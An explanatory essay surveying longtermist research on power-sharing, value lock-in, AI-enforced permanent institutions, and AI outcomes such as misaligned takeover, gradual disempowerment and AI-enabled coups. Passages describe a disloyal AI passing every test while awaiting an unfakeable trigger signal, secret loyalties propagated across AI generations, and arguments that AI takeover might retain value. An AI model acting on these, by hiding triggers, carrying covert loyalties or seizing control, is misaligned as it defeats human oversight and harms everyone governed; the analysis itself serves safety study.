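Trade can't help a moral view that nobody with power holds. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) concludes that having between 10,000 and a million people share power would be best for reaching a near-best future. It assumes that these people differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, and that the correct moral view is linear.

In its main model, a few powerholders are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds, and a few are "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible. Everyone else is easygoing and leaves the distant galaxies to these two groups. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. The table below shows an example in which 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds "destroyers",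 any one of whom would reduce the future's value to zero, at an illustrative rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

Sharing power more widely helps until a bodhisattva is likely to be among the powerholders. Beyond that point, sharing it further adds nothing on average, and does harm if one destroyer can ruin everything. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that a single person could do this, so it gives the last column less weight. It estimates that between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million people are bodhisattvas, a range so wide that the model is little help in determining the exact number of powerholders. The model better supports the claim that rule by one person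 or a small clique is especially dangerous.

The danger may be greater than the table implies, because people who seize power together would probably resemble one another. A dictator might also hear only from flatterers, whereas even ten or a hundred powerholders with different views could challenge one another's thinking. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, a 2026 blog post, summarises a similar argument from a draft by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, that present-day societies benefit when some people explore unusual moral ideas, because a few of these ideas may turn out to be real advances.

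Forethought's author expects the best number of people to share power to be higher than the models imply, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kinds of people who tend to seize it. But sharing power widely isn't always enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, voters could ban something most of them care little about but a minority values enormously.

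### Is the outcome already settled?

Even if convergence and trade give us a 10% chance of a mostly-great future, we may not be able to change that chance much. Forethought's summary of *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* contrasts two reasons for believing in a 10% chance. The outcome might depend on what people do now, or we might be about 90% sure that a great future is out of reach and fairly sure that, if it is within reach, it will happen whatever people do.

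Moorhouse and Attubato model the difference by assuming that a unit of effort always changes the log-odds of success, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by the same amount. The resulting gain in p is proportional to p(1 − p), so effort achieves most when the chance of success is 50% and very little when it is close to 0 or 1. If we are uncertain about p, the expected gain is proportional to

$$E[p(1-p)] = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

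where p̄ is our average estimate. Uncertainty about p therefore always reduces what we can expect to achieve. If we are certain that p is 10%, the result is 0.09. If there is a 90% chance that p is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 91%, the average is still 10%, but the result falls to 0.017, which is 81% lower.

Moorhouse thinks p is most likely close to zero for a civilisation like ours, with about a 10% chance that it lies between 10% and 95%. On his numbers, uncertainty reduces the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. The Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent near-total ignorance, would reduce it by 50%, so his result doesn't depend on an especially extreme view. He argues that uncertainty about survival matters less because we have more evidence about it, including nuclear near misses. Overall, accounting for uncertainty makes work on survival look about twice as good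 relative to work on flourishing.

This matters more once we apply the whole model to the earlier comparison. MacAskill's main illustration puts survival at 0.8 and flourishing at 0.1, which made flourishing 36 times as large a problem. If we treat 0.1 as the probability of a mostly-great future and assume that equal effort changes both log-odds equally, work on flourishing is only 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, times as valuable. Halving that leaves a ratio of a little over 2. But this result depends heavily on the assumption of equal effect, and nobody has measured how much effort changes either probability. Moorhouse is cautious about drawing large conclusions from such abstract categories, and says that a factor of two feels small given how uncertain everything else is.

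A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* agreed that near-best futures are rare, but questioned whether we should aim for such a narrow target. The commenter preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse regions. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect us to miss the target, we might do better to improve society and settle for a future that is very good and easier to reach. But on a linear view, such as the total hedonistic utilitarianism this commenter leans towards, even a very good future could be worth a tiny fraction of the best one, so a small chance of a near-best future could matter more. In practice the two approaches overlap, because wiser institutions would improve society now and also make us better at steering towards the best futures.

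## Lock-in and the persistence of early losses

A change to society, good or bad, has little effect on the total value of the long-run future if later generations reverse it. Suppose humanity lasts a million years and every century would have been equally good. Losing all the value of one century, followed by a full recovery, would reduce the total by 0.01%. People living through a permanent loss of 1% of each century's value might hardly notice it, but it would reduce the total by 100 times as much.

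### Value as the area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, turns this comparison into a general method. He plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If v(t) is the value per year at time t, τ is the number of years humanity has left, and v̄ is the average value per year, then

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt = \bar{v}\,\tau$$

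The method suits only moral views that let us assign value to particular times and add it up. It doesn't fit a view that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, or a bounded view in which value levels off as total wellbeing across all time increases. The method also doesn't discount later value.

Ord then considers small, idealised changes to the curve. The table assumes that something outside our control, such as the death of the Sun, fixes when humanity ends. In the table, d is the size of a shift and g is a multiplier slightly above 1.

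| Change | What happens | Approximate gain in total value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens d years earlier | (final value per year − current value per year) × d |
| Speed-up | History runs g times as fast | (final value per year − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × τ |
| Gain | Every year is better by the amount d | d × τ |
| Enhancement | Every year is g times as good | (g − 1) × v̄τ |
| Safer present | Surviving near-term risks is g times as likely | (g − 1) × v̄τ |

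The opposite of an enhancement is a diminution, which lowers the value of every later year by the same proportion. Permanently mediocre values are a diminution, so they cause a greater loss the longer humanity lasts and the better it could otherwise have done.

An enhancement and a higher chance of survival both multiply expected value. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 81/80, or 1.0125, and so does making every future year 1.25% better. In MacAskill's main illustration, where survival is 0.8 and flourishing is 0.1, the equivalent improvement would raise flourishing to 0.10125.

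Ord warns that many apparent enhancements aren't permanent, because somebody else would have made the same improvement later. Agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever invented it first probably only made it happen sooner. Harms can also be temporary. Extinction is permanent because it leaves nobody to reverse it, but bad values are permanent only if something stops later generations from correcting them.

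For changes that fade, Ord multiplies the effect by a curve that starts at 1 and declines. He suggests calling a change "lasting" if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future, or 100 million years if that future lasts a billion years.

### A race between lock-in and correction

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi define lock-in as entering a state, or its basin of attraction, that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023) define it by what a very well-informed observer could predict. Such an observer is notably uncertain before lock-in about how some important feature of the future will turn out in the long run, and afterwards gives far fewer possibilities a non-trivial probability. This definition covers a ruler who could change course at any time but predictably never will. They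 admit that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and is still willing to listen.

Whether an early loss becomes permanent depends on whether lock-in or correction comes first. The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose a society's values cost it 0.4 of the best feasible value for as long as they last. Each year there is a 1% chance of lock-in and a 3% chance that people correct the values, perhaps through moral insight or trade. Whichever happens first is final. If λ is the rate of lock-in and μ the rate of correction, and both stay constant, then

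$$P(\text{lock-in first}) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}$$

Lock-in comes first with probability 0.25, so the expected permanent loss is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.10. If the rate of lock-in rises to 9% a year, the probability becomes 0.75 and the expected loss 0.30.

The rates of lock-in and correction affect the expected loss only through their ratio, so halving the rate of lock-in would reduce the loss exactly as much as doubling the rate of correction, from 0.10 to about 0.057. If AI made both happen ten times as fast, the expected loss would still be 0.10, though the first of the two would occur after 2.5 years on average instead of 25. The loss grows only if technology speeds up lock-in more than it speeds up moral learning.

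Treating a correction as final is optimistic, because a society that has corrected its values can slip back. Suppose it slips back at a rate of 1% a year and locks in its good values at the same rate. The expected permanent loss then rises from 0.10 to 0.16. Some lock-in is therefore worth having, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest we might want to entrench basic human rights. They also describe institutions that would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

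One argument for expecting some kind of lock-in eventually is that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, a society that lasts long enough will end up in one. In the illustration, too, a final state eventually arrives, and the only uncertainty is which one arrives first.

A regime that looks permanent can still end too soon to have much effect on the total value of the future. Suppose the future would last a billion years, each equally valuable, and a locked-in society has a small, constant chance each year of escaping and fully recovering. The table shows how much of the original loss remains on average.

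| Chance of escape each year | Share of the original loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10% |
| 1 in a billion | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 95% |

If the bad regime has a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year, it lasts a million years on average, more than a hundred times as long as recorded history. Yet the expected loss is only 0.0001, compared with 0.10 if the regime were permanent. On these assumptions, a lock-in does most of its possible damage only if its yearly chance of ending is around one in a billion or less. The loss would be larger if the regime had used up irreplaceable resources, or if the best opportunities came early.

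### Institutions run by AI

No human institution has come close to this. The Aztec empire lasted about a century, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman trace past instability to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change, and rebellion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove all four causes.

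The evidence that leaders' deaths matter is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that if dictators did not age, they would hold power only four years longer on average. Immortal leaders would therefore still need a way to prevent invasions and coups.

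In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to make a constitution permanent:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it the means of enforcement, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and block attempts to build disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
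4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions haven't drifted from its goals.

He compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

Keeping several copies of data protects it extremely well against random faults. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and among five copies about once in 100,000. The storage needed grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the chance of error falls roughly exponentially. But this works only if the faults are independent, and identical minds may all make the same mistake when they encounter the same new argument.

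This makes learning the most likely internal source of failure. An AGI that enforces a constitution has to keep up with a changing world, and if its values are mixed up with its other knowledge, as ours are, learning could change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several safeguards. Less experienced copies could supervise systems that have learned a lot. The institution could reset its systems often. For a hard decision, it could run several copies of the original, brief each one differently, and have them compare conclusions.

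These safeguards have gaps. A disloyal system could behave well in every test while waiting for a signal that the testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. A reloaded original also has to learn what has changed before it can judge, and learning this could change its judgement. For instance, if a constitution was written before anyone built digital minds, it may be unclear whether they can vote, and copies of the original that hear the arguments in different orders may disagree.

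To prevent change, an institution could ban philosophy and other inquiry that causes it or, in the extreme, all new technology. That would make stability much easier to maintain for a few million years. Over longer periods, a ban on new technology could be fatal, because a society that stopped developing technology too early might never be able to leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years.

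Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about stability over longer periods. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments support a probability of at least 20%. In a billion-year future, a lock-in lasting a few million years would cause well under 1% of the possible loss, so the long-run total depends on the claim about longer stability, which they are less sure of.

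The scheme also depends on solving alignment, or at least an easier version of it. The problem would be easier because human-level AI would be enough, and because a dominant institution could ban competitors and so use slow, expensive safety methods. If alignment fails anyway, misaligned AI systems may end up in charge, so humanity probably won't go back to correcting its own mistakes.

An outside attack could end even a loyal institution. To survive, it would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival civilisation. The main uncertainty on Earth is cybersecurity, because a hack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might bring down a centralised one.

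Even if permanent institutions are possible, almost nobody might choose to create one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly argue that lock-in is feasible and leave open how likely it is. MacAskill is more pessimistic, pointing to the many rulers who have tried to eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. This history is good evidence that people will try to entrench their values, but weaker evidence that they would choose to keep the same values for a billion years, particularly if they expected to learn more.

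People could also entrench values without any central enforcer. A zealot might modify his own mind so that no evidence could weaken his faith, and parents or companies might design new minds that share their convictions. MacAskill points out that a dictatorship whose citizens were designed to support it would not need to watch them. This kind of lock-in could still fail if designers disagreed, since conflict between groups with fixed but incompatible convictions might keep changing the world.

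### Claims to star systems

Lock-in can happen without a single world power if defence becomes much easier than attack. MacAskill and Assadi think this is plausible for star systems once technology has matured. An attacker would have to reach and hit targets light-years away, while the defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wanted. Whoever first held a star system could then keep it indefinitely.

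The first division of space would therefore matter greatly, even if it were auctioned rather than claimed by whoever arrived first, since the richest would get the most. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI greatly accelerates technology. He estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base and wait for instructions.

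There is little historical evidence that a defensive advantage can be permanent. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. The argument that star systems could be defended permanently relies on distance, which new weapons can't reduce, but nobody knows what attackers could do with mature technology and millions of years to prepare.

Even perfect defence would lock in only the ownership of star systems. Outsiders couldn't impose a correction, but the owners could still change their values, trade, or give their systems away. If owners who waste their resources get 40% of all star systems, and the owners of a quarter of those systems later reform, the permanent loss would be 0.30 instead of 0.40. For the whole 0.40 to last, the owners would also need some way to keep their values from changing, such as an AI-enforced constitution in every system.

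Aliens are the main outside threat to a locked-in institution, since they might be stronger than any institution from Earth. According to the models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider best, humanity probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have cut off all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies, so an institution that controlled its own cluster by then would never face outsiders again.

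### Short-lived power

A group doesn't need any of these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government could also begin by securing only its own position and decide later which laws to make permanent. He therefore thinks a point of no return could come well before anyone has built a permanent institution, and perhaps could come even now.

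A regime reaches escape velocity only if its annual risk of losing power falls faster than its terms lengthen. Suppose each term is twice as long as the last, but the chance of losing power during a term stays at 20%. If the first term is ten years, 27 terms add up to more than a billion years, and the chance of surviving them all is about 0.2%. If the risk per term instead halves each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 65%. Most past regimes didn't meet this requirement, but a ruler who gains surveillance, loyal robots and an unlimited lifespan within a few decades might.

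MacAskill's more hopeful example is the US constitution, whose liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States led the development of superintelligent AI and built those values into lasting institutions, the founders would have influenced the far future in a way they would have liked. The example shows how early decisions could matter, but it is a poor guide to how often they do, because people remember the constitutions that lasted.

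### Does everything except extinction wash out?

Many people who care about the far future doubt that anything they do, short of preventing extinction, will still matter in a million years. MacAskill and Assadi call this persistence scepticism, the view that dictatorships, world wars and changes in values will eventually stop making a difference. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines a related doubt that also applies to preventing extinction. According to a summary of his article, "epistemic persistence skepticism" is the view that we can so rarely tell which actions will make a lasting difference that our best options, in expectation, are those whose benefits mostly come soon.

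Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, tests the doubt with two simple models. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he compares spending $1 million on public health in the developing world with spending it on research to prevent pandemics. The public health work produces 10,000 extra quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year in full health, while the research might avert an existential catastrophe.

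The benefit of averting a catastrophe is always at risk from later events that would cancel it. Humanity might go extinct anyway a thousand years later, or another civilisation might have taken its place. If p is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, v(t) is the value of civilisation in year t, and r is the yearly rate of such nullifying events, the expected gain is roughly

$$p \int_0^{\infty} v(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

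The exponential term is a case of Ord's declining curve. Suppose, for example, that the research lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 billion, and a surviving civilisation produces 10 billion quality-adjusted life years every year. The expected gain is 0.1 quality-adjusted life years for each year that the difference lasts. The research beats the public health work only if the difference lasts more than 100,000 years on average, so r must be below 1 in 100,000.

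The threshold is much less strict if civilisation grows. Ord notes that a civilisation spreading through space might grow with the cube of time. If such growth doubles the yearly value after a thousand years and raises it to nine times its starting level after two thousand, the research is the better choice whenever r is below about 1 in 2,000.

Nobody knows r, and a small chance that it is tiny can make the research worth more in expectation than the public health work. In the version without growth, the research would be worth only 100 life years if r were 1 in 1,000. But if we are 99.9% sure of that rate and assign the remaining 0.1% to a rate of one in a billion, the second possibility alone adds 100,000 life years to the expected gain, ten times what the public health work achieves.

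Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value and accept decisions that rest on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, however, the case depends heavily on those probabilities. Someone who refuses to gamble on them needs independent reasons to think that effects will last.

Lock-in would be such a reason, because it means that r becomes extremely small. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The comparison illustrates why past change doesn't imply endless change. It doesn't show that history will settle soon, which depends on whether the lock-in mechanisms work and whether people use them.

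MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. Neither estimate comes from a model, and both would be lower for someone who thinks AI-enforced institutions would drift after a few million years.

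To guide action, we also need to know whether a persistent change is an improvement. An event could permanently decide which country dominates the world, yet we might have no idea whether it made the future better or worse. MacAskill therefore looks for effects that are path-dependent, extremely persistent and predictably good or bad. His clearest case is a global dictatorship, because people who seize that much power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

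MacAskill and Assadi also reply that persistence scepticism wouldn't support the priorities of most people who hold it. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, we should maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives, whoever runs it. This differs from what Bostrom calls Maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, because many existential catastrophes leave a civilisation in place.

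This narrower rule doesn't support work on AI alignment, which Ord ranked as the highest priority, because a civilisation run by an AI that had killed every human would still count as having survived. A sceptic could answer that the AI might feel nothing and so create nothing of value. But that holds only if the AI's lack of feeling, or its disregard for beings that do feel, lasts as long as its civilisation. It is hard to see why a flaw in an AI's values should last that long if a flaw in a human government's values can't.

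### When later centuries stay dangerous

Extinction is permanent, but preventing it this century may not have a permanent effect. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much this matters. Suppose each century humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Removing this century's risk entirely, while leaving every later risk unchanged, raises the expected value of the future to v/r. The gain is exactly v, or one century of value, whatever the size of r. Expected value rises from four centuries' worth to five if r is 20%, and from 99 to 100 if r is 1%. A higher risk makes prevention more likely to matter but leaves less future to save, and these two effects cancel.

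High risk also reduces the value of improving the future. At a risk of 20% per century, making every later century 10% better adds only 0.4 centuries of value. High risk also affects the ceiling used to calculate the expected fraction of value lost. If everyone knew that the risk would stay at 20%, only one future in ten thousand would last more than about 41 centuries. An expected four centuries is a loss of about 90% if the ceiling is 41 centuries, and almost 100% if it is a billion years.

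The result changes completely if later risk falls. Suppose the risk this century is r and in every later century it is a lower figure, s. Removing this century's risk then adds

$$v \times \frac{r}{s}$$

With r at 20% and s at 0.1%, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries of value instead of one. But if the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before it falls to 0.1%, removing this century's risk adds only about 28 centuries, because humanity would still have to survive the other nine high-risk centuries. The case for giving near-term extinction astronomical weight therefore depends on expecting a large fall in risk fairly soon.

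Stable institutions might bring about such a fall in risk, but the same stability could keep mediocre values in place. Suppose one society locks in values that produce 0.3 units of value per century and cuts its risk to 0.1% per century, while another stays open and produces 0.9 units per century but faces a 20% risk each century. The expected total is about 300 units for the locked-in society and 3.6 for the open one. The open society has the higher expected value only if it has more than about a one in three chance of soon becoming just as safe while keeping its better values.

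## AI outcomes short of extinction

Most ways AI could permanently lower the value of the future would leave some civilisation in place. In a comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He gave a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of Earth's civilisation, and a somewhat lower chance if the direction of the change has to be predictable. Another commenter asked whether he had allowed for mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or for destructive technologies not yet invented. But even if the first figure were 5%, a forecaster who counted only such events would miss most of what could go wrong.

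### Misaligned takeover

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems gain control of the world and use it for goals that their makers didn't intend. This outcome has a value of 0.02 in the illustrative table. Christiano's 2018 guess was higher, that AI systems flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value we lose by building unaligned AI. He thought more reflection could move this figure to 0% or above 90%.

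In the same illustration, a world with no risk of takeover had an expected value of 0.478. If takeover were worth nine-tenths of that, or 0.43, instead of 0.02, the total expected loss would fall only from 56.8% to 52.7%, because takeover has just a 10% chance of happening. The part of the loss due to takeover risk would fall by about nine-tenths, from 0.046 to about 0.005. Someone who rates unaligned AI this highly can still expect to lose half of attainable value, but has little long-run reason to prevent a takeover.

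Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if we should prefer giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. A good successor's future must therefore be worth at least 90% of the future we would get with aligned AI, which may be far less than 90% of the best feasible future. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, someone who expects aligned AI to lead to a future worth 0.9 should accept only successors worth at least 0.81, while someone who expects 0.2 should accept one worth 0.18.

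Christiano thinks that an AI's goals matter much more for the long run than whether it is conscious, because those goals determine what fills the universe. A conscious AI could use billions of galaxies for something worthless, while an AI that felt nothing could fill them with happy beings. He worried that compassionate people would slide from "we should care about the welfare of AI" to "we should be happy with whatever AI chooses to do". They may picture AI systems as our children, spreading through space and making their own strange kind of art. He argued that it would be just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit.

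An AI's indifference to suffering could also make the outcome worse than extinction. Pain is widespread among animals, probably because it guides behaviour effectively. An indifferent AI might build enormous numbers of workers that felt pain, if that made them work better.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a reply to Christiano, makes a case for a higher value. It suggests that low estimates often come from imagining a paperclip maximiser, or more generally from assuming that AI systems will have alien or random preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to align them. Its evidence that this stereotype is influential includes a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence, and an intuition that comes from a stereotype may still be right. But people who give takeover a value near zero have some burden to justify that estimate, since developers train AI systems on human writing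 and reward them for doing what humans want.

A critic in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* thought that humans who reflected heavily on their values would become more altruistic, and doubted that economic usefulness would be the reason most future beings existed. The critic admitted that none of these considerations made a clear and strong case against unaligned AI. These considerations also depend on humans reflecting this way, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think many people will avoid.

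Christiano's example of a good successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of Earth. If it came from the same range of possible civilisations as ours, it would be hard to say why the universe should go to us instead. He doubted that small differences, such as planets 10% smaller than the real ones, would make such a civilisation much less valuable. Nobody builds AI this way, and he called the strategy implausible. Even if we could build an AI that was probably a good successor, he would prefer aligned AI, because it would let people think for longer before doing anything irreversible.

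### Survivors of a takeover

MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the species has more than a 50% chance, and perhaps an 80% chance, of surviving past 2100, whereas many people assume that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. At the 80% figure, a 10% chance of AI takeover implies a 2% chance of extinction by this route.

His main reason is that today's civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and keeping the species alive would take a tiny fraction of that. So it would be enough for a few AI systems to care very slightly about keeping some humans. They might be nostalgic, want humans for experiments, or have made promises to win human allies.

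If many AI systems compete and build successors, the ones best at seizing resources will multiply, and a faint preference for sparing humans could disappear. The species could also survive a takeover that killed nearly everybody. One commenter thought that a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%, and found a figure such as 35% implausible.

How much value the survivors add to the future depends on the ethical view. Suppose an AI leaves humanity the solar system and the freedom to run it, and creates nothing good or bad elsewhere. If the survivors build Common-sense utopia, the loss is nearly total on a linear view but only 20% on the bounded views that value that utopia at 0.8. People who hold these bounded views have more reason than others to care about how humans survive, including whether they are free or kept like well-treated animals.

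### Gradual disempowerment

AI systems could also end up in control without seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even harmful ideas have needed people to hold them, so beliefs that ruined a community tended to die out with it.

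If AI did the work that companies, governments and cultures need people for, and did it better and more cheaply, they would no longer depend on people. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI make the decisions. As people came to expect automation, they would stop investing in their own skills, which would speed up automation. Their wages would eventually collapse, and production would shift towards whatever the AI systems and their owners were buying. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It might also have AI police and soldiers that never refused an order. AI systems would produce more and more of the culture and eventually consume much of it, so an idea could spread without benefiting humans.

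The obvious remedies can make people more dependent. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the state protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains control over what they see. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison supports the idea that governments would become less accountable, but it can't show the full size of the effect, because even oil states need human officials and soldiers.

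People could lose most of the future's value even as their living standards rise. Suppose the economy grows 10,000-fold while the share serving human purposes falls from 100% to 0.1%. People would have ten times as much as they have today. Crime might fall, public services might improve, and elections might continue. But AI systems would direct 99.9% of resources, perhaps towards vast computing projects that mean nothing to any human. If those projects were worthless and value were proportional to resources, the future would achieve at most a thousandth of its possible value. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, and consider it an "enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life drops below today's level.

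MacAskill suspects that in most scenarios where humans lose control, people will generally feel fairly comfortable about it. If he is right, public dissatisfaction would be a poor warning sign. That comfort might not last under absolute disempowerment, where AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. People then struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy, though virtual entertainment stays cheap.

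David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, drew a parallel with the English aristocracy in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and they could see it happening, yet they mostly didn't share in the new wealth. This is a good example of an entrenched group losing its position without a coup, but it doesn't show that the loss was bad overall, since the new wealth went to other people. With AI, the size of the loss depends on whether the new owners of the wealth do anything worthwhile with it.

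Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough, because the pressure comes from competition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a related one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. If unemployment or political conflict slowed AI development, humans might keep enough influence to reverse the trend. The assumption is more plausible if several countries are competing, because a country that slowed down would fear falling behind.

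### Rule by a small group

Humans could keep control of AI and still lose most of the future's value if only a few people held that control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems that replaced them could obey one person.

A head of state might openly insist that military AI put the leader's orders first. The head of an AI company could have AI researchers build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass the loyalty to its successor, until the armed forces were using systems that answered to that executive. If one project were far ahead of its rivals, its leader might also have exclusive use of millions of AI systems that could plan, hack and design weapons.

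Davidson described possible routes to power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government or build an AI-controlled force of their own. An elected leader could instead use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept everyone else from intervening. Whoever took over the country with the most advanced AI might then be able to take over the world.

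In their announcement of the report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover. Hutchinson gives some reasons to take it more seriously than people did a decade ago. AI has advanced quickly enough that governments struggle to adapt, but slowly enough that ambitious people can see what is coming and plan for it. She also thinks that the US federal government respects the separation of powers less than it did. But she suspects that opinion has also changed for other reasons, such as power struggles at AI companies becoming more visible.

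The 16 respondents to a survey that MacAskill ran at a summit in February 2026 ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first and misaligned power-seeking AI second as areas for a highly capable person to work on. The sample was small and probably unrepresentative. The question was also about priorities, so a high rank could mean respondents thought the problem was neglected rather than likely.

The value of a future under a few rulers depends on what they want and whether they would change their minds. In the earlier models of shared power, a randomly chosen dictator had a very low chance of wanting the best use of distant galaxies. People outside the ruling group could fare especially badly. One commenter on the coups report feared that everyone outside the country controlling the AI might eventually die out, citing how little empathy people now show for citizens of starving or war-torn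 countries.

### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He starts from the view that the AI systems of early 2025 lived up to human moral standards better than most humans do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, and everyday life sometimes still does. Developers mostly reward AI systems for being kind, honest and helpful, and can monitor them much more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

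But a takeover would be evidence about whoever carried it out. If an AI seized power, its training would have failed badly in at least one respect. We also know less about the values of future AI systems than about the range of human values, so the AI systems willing to seize power could be much worse than average.

This could reverse the comparison. Suppose, for example, that moral scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. If every person or AI system that scores below −1 seizes power, the people who do so average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. If AI scores also had a standard deviation of 1, the AI systems that seized power would average about −1.4, slightly better than the people.

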